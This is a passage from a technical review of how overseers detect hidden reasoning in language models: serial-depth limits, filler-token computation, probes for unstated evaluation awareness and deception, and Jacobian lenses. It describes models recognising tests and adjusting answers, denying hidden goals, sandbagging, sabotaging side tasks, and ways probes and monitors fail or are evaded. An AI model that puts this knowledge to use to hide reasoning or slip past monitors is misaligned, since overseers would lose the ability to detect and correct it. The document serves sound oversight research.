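where $C$ ranges over the circuits that compute $f_\theta$ and $P$ over the paths from input to output in each. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, since otherwise a giant lookup table could compute anything in very few steps. The *opaque serial depth* is the same quantity measured between points that a person can read. For an ordinary language model those points are the tokens, so it is the depth of one forward pass.

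A network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output shows how the counting works. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies a nonlinear function (1 step). The second multiplies (1 step), adds four numbers in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function again (1 step). The output layer multiplies (1 step) and adds (2 steps), which brings the total to 9. Adding $n$ numbers in pairs takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds, so widening a network adds much less depth than stacking more layers.

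Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is intractable, so all the published values are upper bounds. For the Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds of 4,490 at 1 billion parameters and 11,662 at 27 billion, both at the longest context each model supports. Context length accounts for only 340 of the 11,662. Their automatic calculator gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only a few of its sub-networks on each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which has a similar number of active parameters.

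Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximation for a standard transformer with $L$ layers, $d$ numbers per activation and a context of $S$ tokens:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

With 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per activation and 131,072 tokens of context, this comes to 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Their gates may compute any function of two 32-bit values, so a model gets a lower number than under the earlier rules (1,954 for Gemma 3 1B). Numbers are therefore comparable only within one scheme. By their count, no open model that reasons in written text exceeds 17,000. Depth in open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of active parameter count. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to double only every three to four years.

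These steps are far smaller than steps of reasoning. Adding up 8,192 products takes 13 steps, and that sum might be a small part of recalling one fact. Some steps don't contribute to reasoning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a repeated normalization of 16 numbers, with no learned parameters, adds 200 steps in each of 61 layers, or 12,200 in total. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. The measure is more useful for comparing architectures than for estimating how long a chain of reasoning could be.

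### Designs that raise the limit

The limit depends on text being the only way back to the lower layers. Several existing or proposed designs add another route:

| Design | What the model passes on unread | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | nothing | one forward pass |
| Looped transformer, which repeats its layers $k$ times per token | activations, between loops | about $k$ passes |
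| Recurrent layers | a hidden state, from token to token | grows in proportion to the length of the text |
| Latent chain of thought, $n$ steps | the final activation, as the next input | $n$ passes |
| Persistent memory of activations | stored activations, between sessions | no limit set by the architecture |

If the 60-layer model above reasoned in 1,000 latent steps, its bound would rise from 5,160 to about 5.2 million. Some designs look recurrent but add much less depth. Mamba layers usually run token by token, but a parallel calculation gives the same result in far fewer sequential steps, so their depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's. The same is true of the delta-attention layers in Kimi K3.

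The measured depth depends on which points count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count a point as readable only if the model first learned to produce its tokens by imitating human-understandable material, nobody has since added new kinds of output, and training has not turned the tokens into a code for some other type of data. A developer can check these conditions before training starts. However, a chain of thought still counts as readable if reinforcement learning has made it garbled. A low depth therefore shows that long reasoning has to pass through the text, but a person may be unable to follow it.

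A model with high depth can also be fairly transparent. DiffusionGemma, a Google model that refines a block of text over several rounds, passes activations as well as tokens from one round to the next, so Sheffield and colleagues class it as deep. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) argues that the model keeps most of the transparency of written reasoning, but warns that future latent-reasoning models may not.

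For closed models, overseers mostly depend on what the developer discloses. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of GPT-6 Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models.

### What models solve without writing

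A trained model may use only a little of its depth. Researchers test how much it uses by making it answer immediately and seeing how hard a problem it can solve. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) summarized the result as a 50% time horizon, the time a person would need for problems that the model gets right half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on competition mathematics, and model horizons had been doubling about every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so the doubling rate is more reliable than the 3.5-minute figure.

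Newer models have much longer no-CoT time horizons. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Greenblatt's trend predicts about 7 minutes for September 2026, when OpenAI published Astra's system card. The two estimates use different tasks, and Astra's is rough because the model did so well on the existing tasks. Still, an overseer who relies on measurements from 2025 would probably greatly underestimate how much a current model can work out before it writes.

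The time a task takes a human doesn't show how many steps the model took in a row. Chains of factual look-ups come closer, because each look-up needs the result of the one before. A two-step, or two-hop, example is naming the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Older results were mixed, partly because a model may have seen both facts together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled this out by teaching invented facts to models such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out the intermediate step, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real-world one.

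In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026), the facts are all natural, but the questions link unrelated ones and have so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. The best results were:

| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model performed at or near chance on four hops, but this is not the architectural limit. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. With the tables, the model only had to match strings, so recalling the facts seems to have been a large part of the difficulty. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because users can't switch off its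 reasoning. Greenblatt counted any answer that came back with reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

Scores like these are a lower bound on what a model can do silently. Sheffield and colleagues note that a model may not use its full ability when told to answer at once, or may deliberately underperform. Fine-tuning the model on the task would bring out more of its existing ability, but might also teach it a new one.

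### Gains from meaningless tokens

A model can do more computation without writing it out if it has more token positions. The simplest way to add positions is to put filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. The filler is the same for every question, so it carries no information about any of them. It also doesn't let the model compute a longer chain of dependent steps, because nothing specific to the question returns from the top layer to the bottom, so any extra computation has to happen in parallel.

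*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that filler did not improve the performance of Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 on common benchmarks. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) found that later models do benefit. Counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51% on 907 fairly easy competition problems, and dots and lorem ipsum worked about as well. On generated arithmetic, counting to 100 raised its score from 47% to 59%, and stating the problem ten times had a similar effect. The earliest model to benefit measurably was Claude 3 Opus, so the ability had existed for well over a year before anyone reported it.

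*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on two tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt and the same 1,000 problems with and without filler. Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic, close to Greenblatt's result, and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.7 points on arithmetic. Counting did not significantly improve the results of Qwen3-235B or GLM-5. The largest gain, 30 points for Opus 4.6, is unreliable because the researchers could not insert the filler into that model's answer themselves, which may have affected which answers they scored.

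They also tested whether filler could help a model pursue a second goal. The system prompt told the model to multiply two numbers but to output "N/A" if the product was odd. With filler, Opus 4.5 followed the rule on 44.5% of the odd products, up from 33.5%, and multiplied as accurately as before. Filler gave no significant gain on two harder rules. A product is odd exactly when both factors are odd, so the model could apply the first rule without multiplying, which weakens the result as evidence of hidden work. Qwen3-235B went from 0% to 98.8% on that rule, but its multiplication became much less accurate.

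A gain from filler does not prove that the model used the filler positions to work on the question. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked those positions from attending to any earlier text, Qwen3-235B still benefited from filler on multiplication problems given without worked examples. The filler positions could not have held anything about the question, but they may have helped by changing where the answer position attends. To establish hidden computation, researchers have to find the intermediate results and show that the answer depends on them.

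### Recovering the hidden steps

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, did both for two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They chose tasks whose intermediate values are known, and filler raised accuracy on all of them:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one recalled fact | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
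| Give the last letter of a name the model must recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

To decode the filler, they applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position. The logit lens multiplies an intermediate activation by the model's unembedding matrix. They subtracted the average result across examples, to remove words that appear whatever the question is, and added up the remaining scores across positions. They then gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model to interpret. This recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases, with no training or labels. The interpreting model might have worked out the answers itself, so they also gave it lists with the true values removed. These controls indicated that it was choosing from the candidates in the list. Without the interpreting model, the right value was among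 the top two tokens in 35% to 85% of cases.

When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, the first appeared in the early filler positions, the second appeared later, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both facts still appeared but the sum did not, so it had recalled the facts but failed to add them. In the chain of equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as they did without filler, only spread over more positions, as the architectural limit predicts.

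The causal test used pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. It copied the stored keys and values that attention reads at the filler positions (the KV cache) from the first question's run into the second's. With 100 dots, the typical rank of the first question's answer among the second run's possible outputs rose from 96th to 11th. In the equations task, it rose from 236th to 15th. The model output the transplanted answer in only 13% of cases with dots and 6.4% with equations. When its output changed in other cases, it usually gave neither question's answer. So the filler contents influence the answer, but the model also relies on what it computed elsewhere.

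These tasks break down into values that often fit in a single token. Results are much weaker on competition problems, which don't break down as neatly. Researchers tested activation readers, language models trained to describe another model's activations in sentences, on Greenblatt's set of about 900 competition problems. They made open models answer immediately and had the readers describe the last activation before the answer. One of the best examples came from Gemma 3 27B, which got 15% of the problems right. When the problem asked for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), the description included the slope formula, the value 14/7 and the answer 2. Descriptions this coherent were rare even on the 123 easiest problems. Of Gemma's 763 wrong answers, only two came with a description that clearly pointed to the mistake.

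One of those two shows how easily a causal test can mislead. When asked for the smallest $n$ for which $2^n - 1$ and $2^n + 1$ are both composite, Gemma answered 561. According to the description, Gemma was looking for the smallest pseudoprime, which would explain the error. When the researchers edited the description to mention powers of two and steered the activation accordingly, Gemma gave the correct answer, 6. But across 65 problems, steering with the edit written for each problem corrected 11 answers, and steering with an edit from a random other problem corrected 10, so almost any steering seems to have been enough. The readers may also have guessed plausible steps from the problem and the likely answer, which they could partly recover from the activation. A description without intermediate steps is therefore poor evidence that the model took none.

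### Short inferences fit in one pass

A bound on depth limits how long a chain of silent reasoning can be, whatever its subject. This helps most with plans that a model would have to develop and revise. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of a model starting an unauthorized copy of itself inside the company that built it. In a standard transformer, much of that planning should have to pass through the chain of thought. But the limit applies only between one token and the next, so a model could still carry a plan forward in text that looks innocent. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports no evidence of concealed reasoning of this kind, and suggests that the risk of the model evading its monitors may largely be confined to tasks that need less reasoning.

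Much of what an overseer wants to find takes far fewer steps than a plan. To conclude "this is a test", a model may need only to notice that an email's details are implausibly convenient, and in the blackmail scenario the lens showed "fake" before Claude had written a word. A model that can chain three factual look-ups in one pass has enough depth to infer that it is being tested, recall what graders reward and adjust its answer. It also doesn't need to work out a policy that training has already stored in its weights. Any realistic limit on depth would still allow these inferences, and the model can make a new one at every token. An overseer of a standard transformer can start with the text when looking for long reasoning, but must also search the activations to find short inferences.

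## Testing for a suspected computation with probes

If an overseer can name a short inference, such as "this is a test", and collect examples of it, a probe is the easiest way to look for it in the activations. The overseer writes contrasting examples, chooses a layer and token position, fits a linear classifier, tests it on unfamiliar situations, sets an alarm threshold and confirms the result with an intervention. Each step can produce convincing results for reasons unrelated to the inference.

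Unverbalized evaluation awareness is a good case to follow through these steps, because what models write about being tested is becoming less informative. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) finding that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, identified 45.5% of evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being evaluated unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%.

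### A habit that outlasts the words

To study a model's unstated awareness of being tested, researchers train it to have a visible habit that depends on that awareness. Hua and colleagues trained models on invented documents in which evaluators like Python type hints (notes in code on what kind of value a variable holds) and ordinary users prefer code without them. If such a model uses more type hints than usual, it has probably classified the task as a test.

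Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026), in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, resampled parts of such a model's reasoning until they detected no mention of being evaluated. Their main model, a version of Nemotron, still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in evaluation-like contexts than in deployment-like ones. In a smaller Qwen3.5 model, the gap was 65.3 points. The researchers also trained linear probes on text unrelated to coding and applied them to the coding answers that followed the resampled reasoning. The probes reached an AUC of 0.81 in Nemotron and 0.71 in Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 had the lower AUC despite its much larger gap in behaviour, so a probe's score is a poor guide to how much the state affects behaviour.

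A gap in behavior that remains after resampling may still depend on the written reasoning. In a similar experiment at UK AISI, a model used type hints about 70% of the time when told it was being evaluated and 12% when told it was deployed, and all of the excess was in responses that explicitly mentioned evaluation. With reasoning switched off, the rates were about 25% and 11%. But when the researcher resampled the reasoning to remove these mentions, the model still used type hints in about half of its responses, more than it did without reasoning. The remaining reasoning probably carried some of the effect, for example through remarks about professional coding standards that never refer to a test. The results also depended on the wording of the prompts, and most other wordings produced much less evaluation awareness, whether stated or unstated.

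Researchers need to check that a model in a "no reasoning" condition did not reason. In *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, Kroiz, Kocher and Hua had to discard 17% of the responses in that condition because the model had reasoned anyway.

### Fitting the classifier

A linear probe turns the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h_{\ell,t} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

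The direction $w$ has one weight for each number in the activation, and $b$ is a constant. Given examples with labels $y_i$ of 1 (test) or 0 (real use), training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

which penalises confident errors most. A simpler probe skips the training and sets $w = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, the average activation over the test examples minus the average over the others.

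Fitting a probe is the easiest step and the least informative. One of the training sets in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) holds 203 hand-written questions, such as whether the model knows it is undergoing an evaluation. The model in that study, Llama-3.3-70B, has 8,192 numbers in each activation, and a linear classifier has a weight for each one. With so many more weights than examples, the classifier can almost always separate the training set perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only its accuracy on examples kept out of the fit is evidence about the model.

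### The format objection

The held-out examples can mislead too, if their two classes differ in the same superficial way as those in the training set, as they may have done for the probes of Heidari and colleagues. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied format and context independently. She trained one probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions against users' messages, and another on all four combinations. The figures are the share of prompts that each probe classed as evaluation, in Llama-3.1-8B:

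| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned nothing useful except the format. Rewriting users' messages in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, barely changed its output. The second probe seems to fix this, but its test items came from the same four sources as its training items, and all the conversational test items came from a single dataset, so it may have learned to recognise that dataset. Neither probe classed any prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks as evaluation, although *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that its own probes flagged safety evaluations in the larger Llama.

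The wording of the training prompts matters as much as their layout. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) paired six ways of announcing a test with six ways of announcing ordinary use, and put each of the 36 pairings around identical task text. Probe directions built from the same pairing but different tasks were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction). Directions from different pairings had a similarity of 0.37.

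This is enough to reverse a published conclusion. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that probe scores follow a regular trend with size across 15 models, while a later study found the opposite trend. In Noël's four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and size ran from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pairing, a range that includes both published results. A classifier that only counts words can also separate the two classes in the test set used in this line of work, with an AUC of 0.993. For one of the two studies, directions that carried no information about evaluation reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

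Both critics object to the evidence that models represent being tested, but neither claims that models don't represent it. Chaudhary and colleagues' trend survived the one correction that Noël could apply to it. Montoya and colleagues' probes transferred from ordinary text to code, which answers part of the objection, because probes that relied on the layout of the training prompts probably wouldn't have transferred. For comparisons between models, Noël recommends reporting every wording separately, scoring a direction built from shuffled labels in the same way, and using at least nine wordings instead of the usual one. Nine is enough only if models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

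Deception probes have the same weakness. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) attributes 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes to the design of the system prompt, far more than to the choice of layer or training data.

### Where and when to look

A probe reads one layer and position, or a fixed combination of several, and the best choice is rarely obvious. Trying every layer and reporting the best score exaggerates the result, because some layer will do well by luck. The best layer also changes with the test items, and typically moved across 26% of the network's depth when Noël resampled them. The overseer should therefore choose the layer using separate data or average over several layers.

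The most useful position for a probe may come before the model has written anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, such as a weather service, or answer without one. They trained probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B at nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the final decision. At the first position, the probes already predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 on both benchmarks in both models. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, accuracy fell, but it recovered to nearly perfect by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

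This is strong evidence of an early leaning, but "decision" may be too strong a word, because the prediction changed the rest of the time. Part of the early signal may also reflect how obvious the request is. On one benchmark, the examples that call for a tool come from one subset and those with no suitable tool come from another, so the probe may partly be detecting which subset an example came from.

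In long inputs, the overseer also has to decide how to combine scores from many tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained these probes only on shorter inputs and then tested them on prompts that mostly ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens:

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
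|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens (linear) | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average, with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging a probe's scores across tokens dilutes a short signal with the surrounding text, while taking the maximum gives every harmless token a chance to cause a false positive. Detecting a brief thought about being tested in a long agent transcript would pose the same problem.

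### Testing on unfamiliar situations

The hardest test of evaluation-awareness probes so far comes from *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. Most earlier work labels a prompt by its source, which doesn't show whether the model recognised it as a test. Asking the model whether it did changes the input. The researchers instead trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. They then fitted ten linear probes on the original model, which hadn't been trained to use the symbol, and used them to predict from the trained model's earlier activations whether § would appear.

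None of the probes was reliable. The best had a median AUC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts. It reached 0.794 on real users' messages but was no better than chance on two sets about evaluation awareness. It also reached 0.850 on a set of reasoning problems, but this means little because the prompt's first word, "Answer" or "Make", predicts the symbol in that set with an AUC of 0.973. The four probes built from prompts that announce the context had median AUCs between 0.45 and 0.56.

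The symbol is an imperfect label. It appeared mostly on prompts that look like exam questions, and it had a slightly negative association with the original model's written suspicions about a request's purpose, so a probe for such suspicions would score badly against this label even if it worked. Fine-tuning may also have changed the representation. The result still limits what we can conclude from Montoya and colleagues' higher scores, because a probe that distinguishes evaluation-like contexts from deployment-like ones may still fail to identify the individual prompts on which the model itself concludes that it is being evaluated.

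A probe may fail on new material because it uses the wrong direction or because the activations contain no usable signal. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection, helps distinguish these cases by training a fresh probe on half of the new dataset and scoring it on the other half. If the fresh probe succeeds where the old one failed, the new activations contain a usable signal and the old probe was using the wrong direction.

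Deception probes have transferred better, at least with much more training data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. Half of the transcripts contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. The researchers often add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", score the activations once with the answer "Yes" filled in and once with "No", and subtract one score from the other. This largely cancels out whatever the two versions share, including the format of the conversation. However, the added question may prompt the model to make a judgement that it would not otherwise have made.

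Their most informative test used two models that both deny the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. A reader can't tell from the text alone which is lying, but a probe separated the two with an AUC of 0.995. The two networks may also differ in other ways. Across eight models with hidden goals, the probe's median AUC was 0.908, while the model's own relative probability of admitting or denying untruthfulness gave 0.913. So on most of these models, the overseer could have obtained the answer from the logits, as in the logic task of Villuri and colleagues.

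### Setting the threshold

AUC measures how well a probe ranks deceptive text above harmless text, so a probe with a high AUC can still miss many deceptive transcripts once an alarm threshold is set to keep false positives rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents under pressure, a probe for falsified statements had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts when the threshold was set to flag 2% of harmless turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. Gemini generated the transcripts, while the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed them, so this probe cannot have detected anything that Gemini computed and left out of the text.

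Rarity makes the problem worse. Let $s$ be the sensitivity, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ the share of interactions that are real cases. Then

$$\text{share of flags that are real} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a probe has 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate, and that one interaction in 1,000 is a real case. Out of 100,000 interactions, 100 are real and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 flags, about 9%, are real. For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%, and few of the studies here measure performance at that level.

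The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per turn or per conversation. At a rate of 1% per turn, if errors on different turns were independent, about 39% of harmless 50-turn conversations would set off at least one alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) argues for checking the unit of counting and the calibration of the threshold separately from the AUC. It also treats the ageing of a monitor after a model update as a separate problem. A threshold that once gave 1% false alarms may give a different rate on a new model or new users.

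### Confirming the result by intervention

To test whether the early signal affects the decision, Esakkiraja and colleagues took the difference in average activations between tool and no-tool cases and added a multiple of it to the models' activations. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions when the models reasoned first, depending on the model, benchmark and direction of steering. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. The written reasoning often included made-up justifications for the new choice. For example, when Qwen3-4B was asked to play a song but had only a volume control, the unsteered model explained that it couldn't. The steered model wrote a justification for setting the volume to 100 and then did so.

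Detection and control don't always succeed together, for the reasons that Sadeghi and Becker found, so a successful intervention doesn't validate a detector. In the § model, one direction built from announced contexts was no better than chance as a detector (median AUC 0.485). Yet steering with it raised the symbol's rate on a set of harmful requests from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way lowered the rate on users' messages from 14.8% to 0.9%. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports similar mismatches between detection and control for deception.

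The direction may also encode something besides the suspected state. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* splits the usual direction into one for recognising the situation and one for choosing the behaviour. Steering with the first made a model act more as it does under evaluation, without a matching rise in how often it mentioned evaluation. In Kimi-K2.5, however, steering with a direction built from fictional and real scenarios changed both awareness and harmfulness. An overseer who saw only the change in behaviour could easily have attributed it to awareness.

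### Probes in production

Laboratories already run probes on live traffic, mainly to catch misuse by customers. Work by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini against cyberattack requests. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed, so it requires more than 10,000 times less computation than having a language model read each prompt. Kramár and colleagues set the threshold for flagging a prompt by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks. It missed 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten to evade detection.

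Because of the base-rate problem, a flag usually triggers a second check instead of a refusal. Kramár and colleagues rely on the probe when its score is very high or very low and send the other prompts to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either classifier alone, though the margins of error were wide. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also screens every exchange with a classifier that uses little compute and escalates the exchanges it flags, which cut the computing overhead by a factor of 5.4. It then combines linear probes with separate classifiers to reduce the overhead further.

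In the example above, suppose a second check kept 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms. About 63% of the remaining flags would then be real. But the second check in these systems reads text, which may contain no sign of an unverbalized computation. An overseer confirming a flag for silent evaluation awareness needs another method that uses the activations, or an experiment on that conversation.

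For monitoring the model itself, the best evidence comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who gave agents a hidden side task in simulated workplaces. They compared their probes with Kimi K3, which monitored the agent by reading its actions. When both were set to flag 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began. They set each threshold on the test data, so live performance would probably be lower. Some of the probe's lead may also come from the agent's activations reflecting its instructions, since Kimi K3 couldn't see the agent's system prompt or reasoning.

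### What a probe cannot find

A probe learns only the distinction its training examples show. One trained to detect false statements will miss a misleading answer in which every sentence is true. Even "deception" may be too broad a category for one probe. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, choosing a single best probe for all kinds of deception improved the AUC by 0.032, while matching probes to kinds after the fact improved it by 0.108. Overseers also will not write examples of a computation they have not thought of.

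Labelled examples are hardest to get for computations the model never expresses, which is where a probe would be most useful. Researchers can't directly check whether a model silently recognised a given test, so they rely on prompts that state the context, reasoning in which the model mentions the test, or habits deliberately trained into the model. Each of these may differ from cases where the model recognises a test without being told and doesn't mention it. Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, don't need labels, but their descriptions can also be wrong.

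A linear probe can also miss information that is spread over several layers and tokens or stored as a combination of features. Hollinsworth and colleagues found little difference between linear and more complex probes on most of the larger models. But on Kimi K3, an ensemble of linear probes reached an AUC of 0.89 on the sabotage task, compared with 0.98 for probes that combined many layers and tokens. A probe with greater capacity may also work out the answer itself, which is the risk described earlier in terms of usable information.

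Finally, the input has to activate the information that the probe is meant to detect. One of the eight models with hidden goals had learned to underperform at mathematics and to deny it. The probe barely detected this lie, with an AUC of 0.63, but adding an example of the behaviour to the context raised the AUC to 0.93. Another model promoted a fictional cloud provider only to customers the system prompt identified as enterprise users. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials of this goal to enterprise users but only 2% of its denials to free users, no more than the probe's false-alarm rate.

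## Listing active concepts with lenses and sparse autoencoders

Lenses and sparse autoencoders, unlike probes, don't require the overseer to decide in advance what to look for. They turn an activation into a list of words or features, and the overseer searches the list for anything that the prompt and the answer don't explain. Interpreting the list is the hard part, because almost any list of words suggests a story about what the model was doing.

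### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which Brauer and colleagues used on rows of dots, applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to an activation as if it came from the final layer. This works fairly well in late layers, since each layer only adds to the residual stream. In earlier layers, the model represents the same concepts along different directions, and the logit lens mostly returns meaningless fragments. The tuned lens is meant to correct for this with a linear map at each layer, trained to match the model's final output, but the map learns to predict the answer. On a question whose answer was "red" because an unnamed planet was Mars, the tuned lens showed "red" from just over a third of the way through the network and ranked "Mars" lower.

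In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It is based on what a small change to an activation does to the model's later output. Suppose someone adds a small vector $\delta$ to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes up through the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later positions too. At any position $t' \ge t$, the final-layer activation then shifts by approximately

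$$D_{t,t'}\,\delta, \qquad \text{where } D_{t,t'} = \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

The matrix of derivatives $D_{t,t'}$ is the Jacobian. It differs for every prompt and every pair of positions, so the method averages it over all of them:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}\big(D_{t,t'}\big) \quad \text{over all prompts and all pairs with } t \le t'$$

Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, drawn from text like that used in pretraining. This gives one fixed matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by that matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps, normalization and unembedding:

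$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Sorting the result gives a ranked list of words. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

The averaging separates what the model is disposed to say from what it is about to say. Suppose the pattern for "France" is active. Strengthening it makes "Paris" more likely if the prompt asks for a capital, and "euro" more likely if it asks for a currency. These effects depend on the question, so they mostly average out over a thousand unrelated texts. The greater tendency to say "France" at some later point recurs across texts, so it remains in the average. The lens therefore shows "France" for either question, although the model is about to say "Paris" or "euro".

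Each word $w$ also has a direction, $v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w$, where $u_w$ is the word's row in the unembedding matrix. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that the average of the derivatives is the derivative of the average score. To a first approximation, adding $v_w$ is therefore the fastest way to raise the average score of $w$ across contexts, so the same vectors can be used for both reading and steering.

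Anthropic invited a review from Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he attributes most of the lens's advantage on the paper's tests to its use of later positions, because versions limited to the current token only mildly outperformed the logit lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the Jacobian is large for only a few pairs of positions and proposes building the lens from those pairs alone, on the view that the others add noise.

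The J-lens takes little data or compute to build. Ten passages were enough to beat both older lenses, and Nanda's team built one for Qwen3.5-397B from four passages in about an hour on eight GPUs. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, where each prompt had a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these words best on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. On two-hop questions, deleting the J-lens direction for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as deleting the direction from either older lens. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found a similar advantage over the logit lens in Minerva-7B, an open model, but its causal tests used only 25 prompts.

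### A small part of the activation with a large effect

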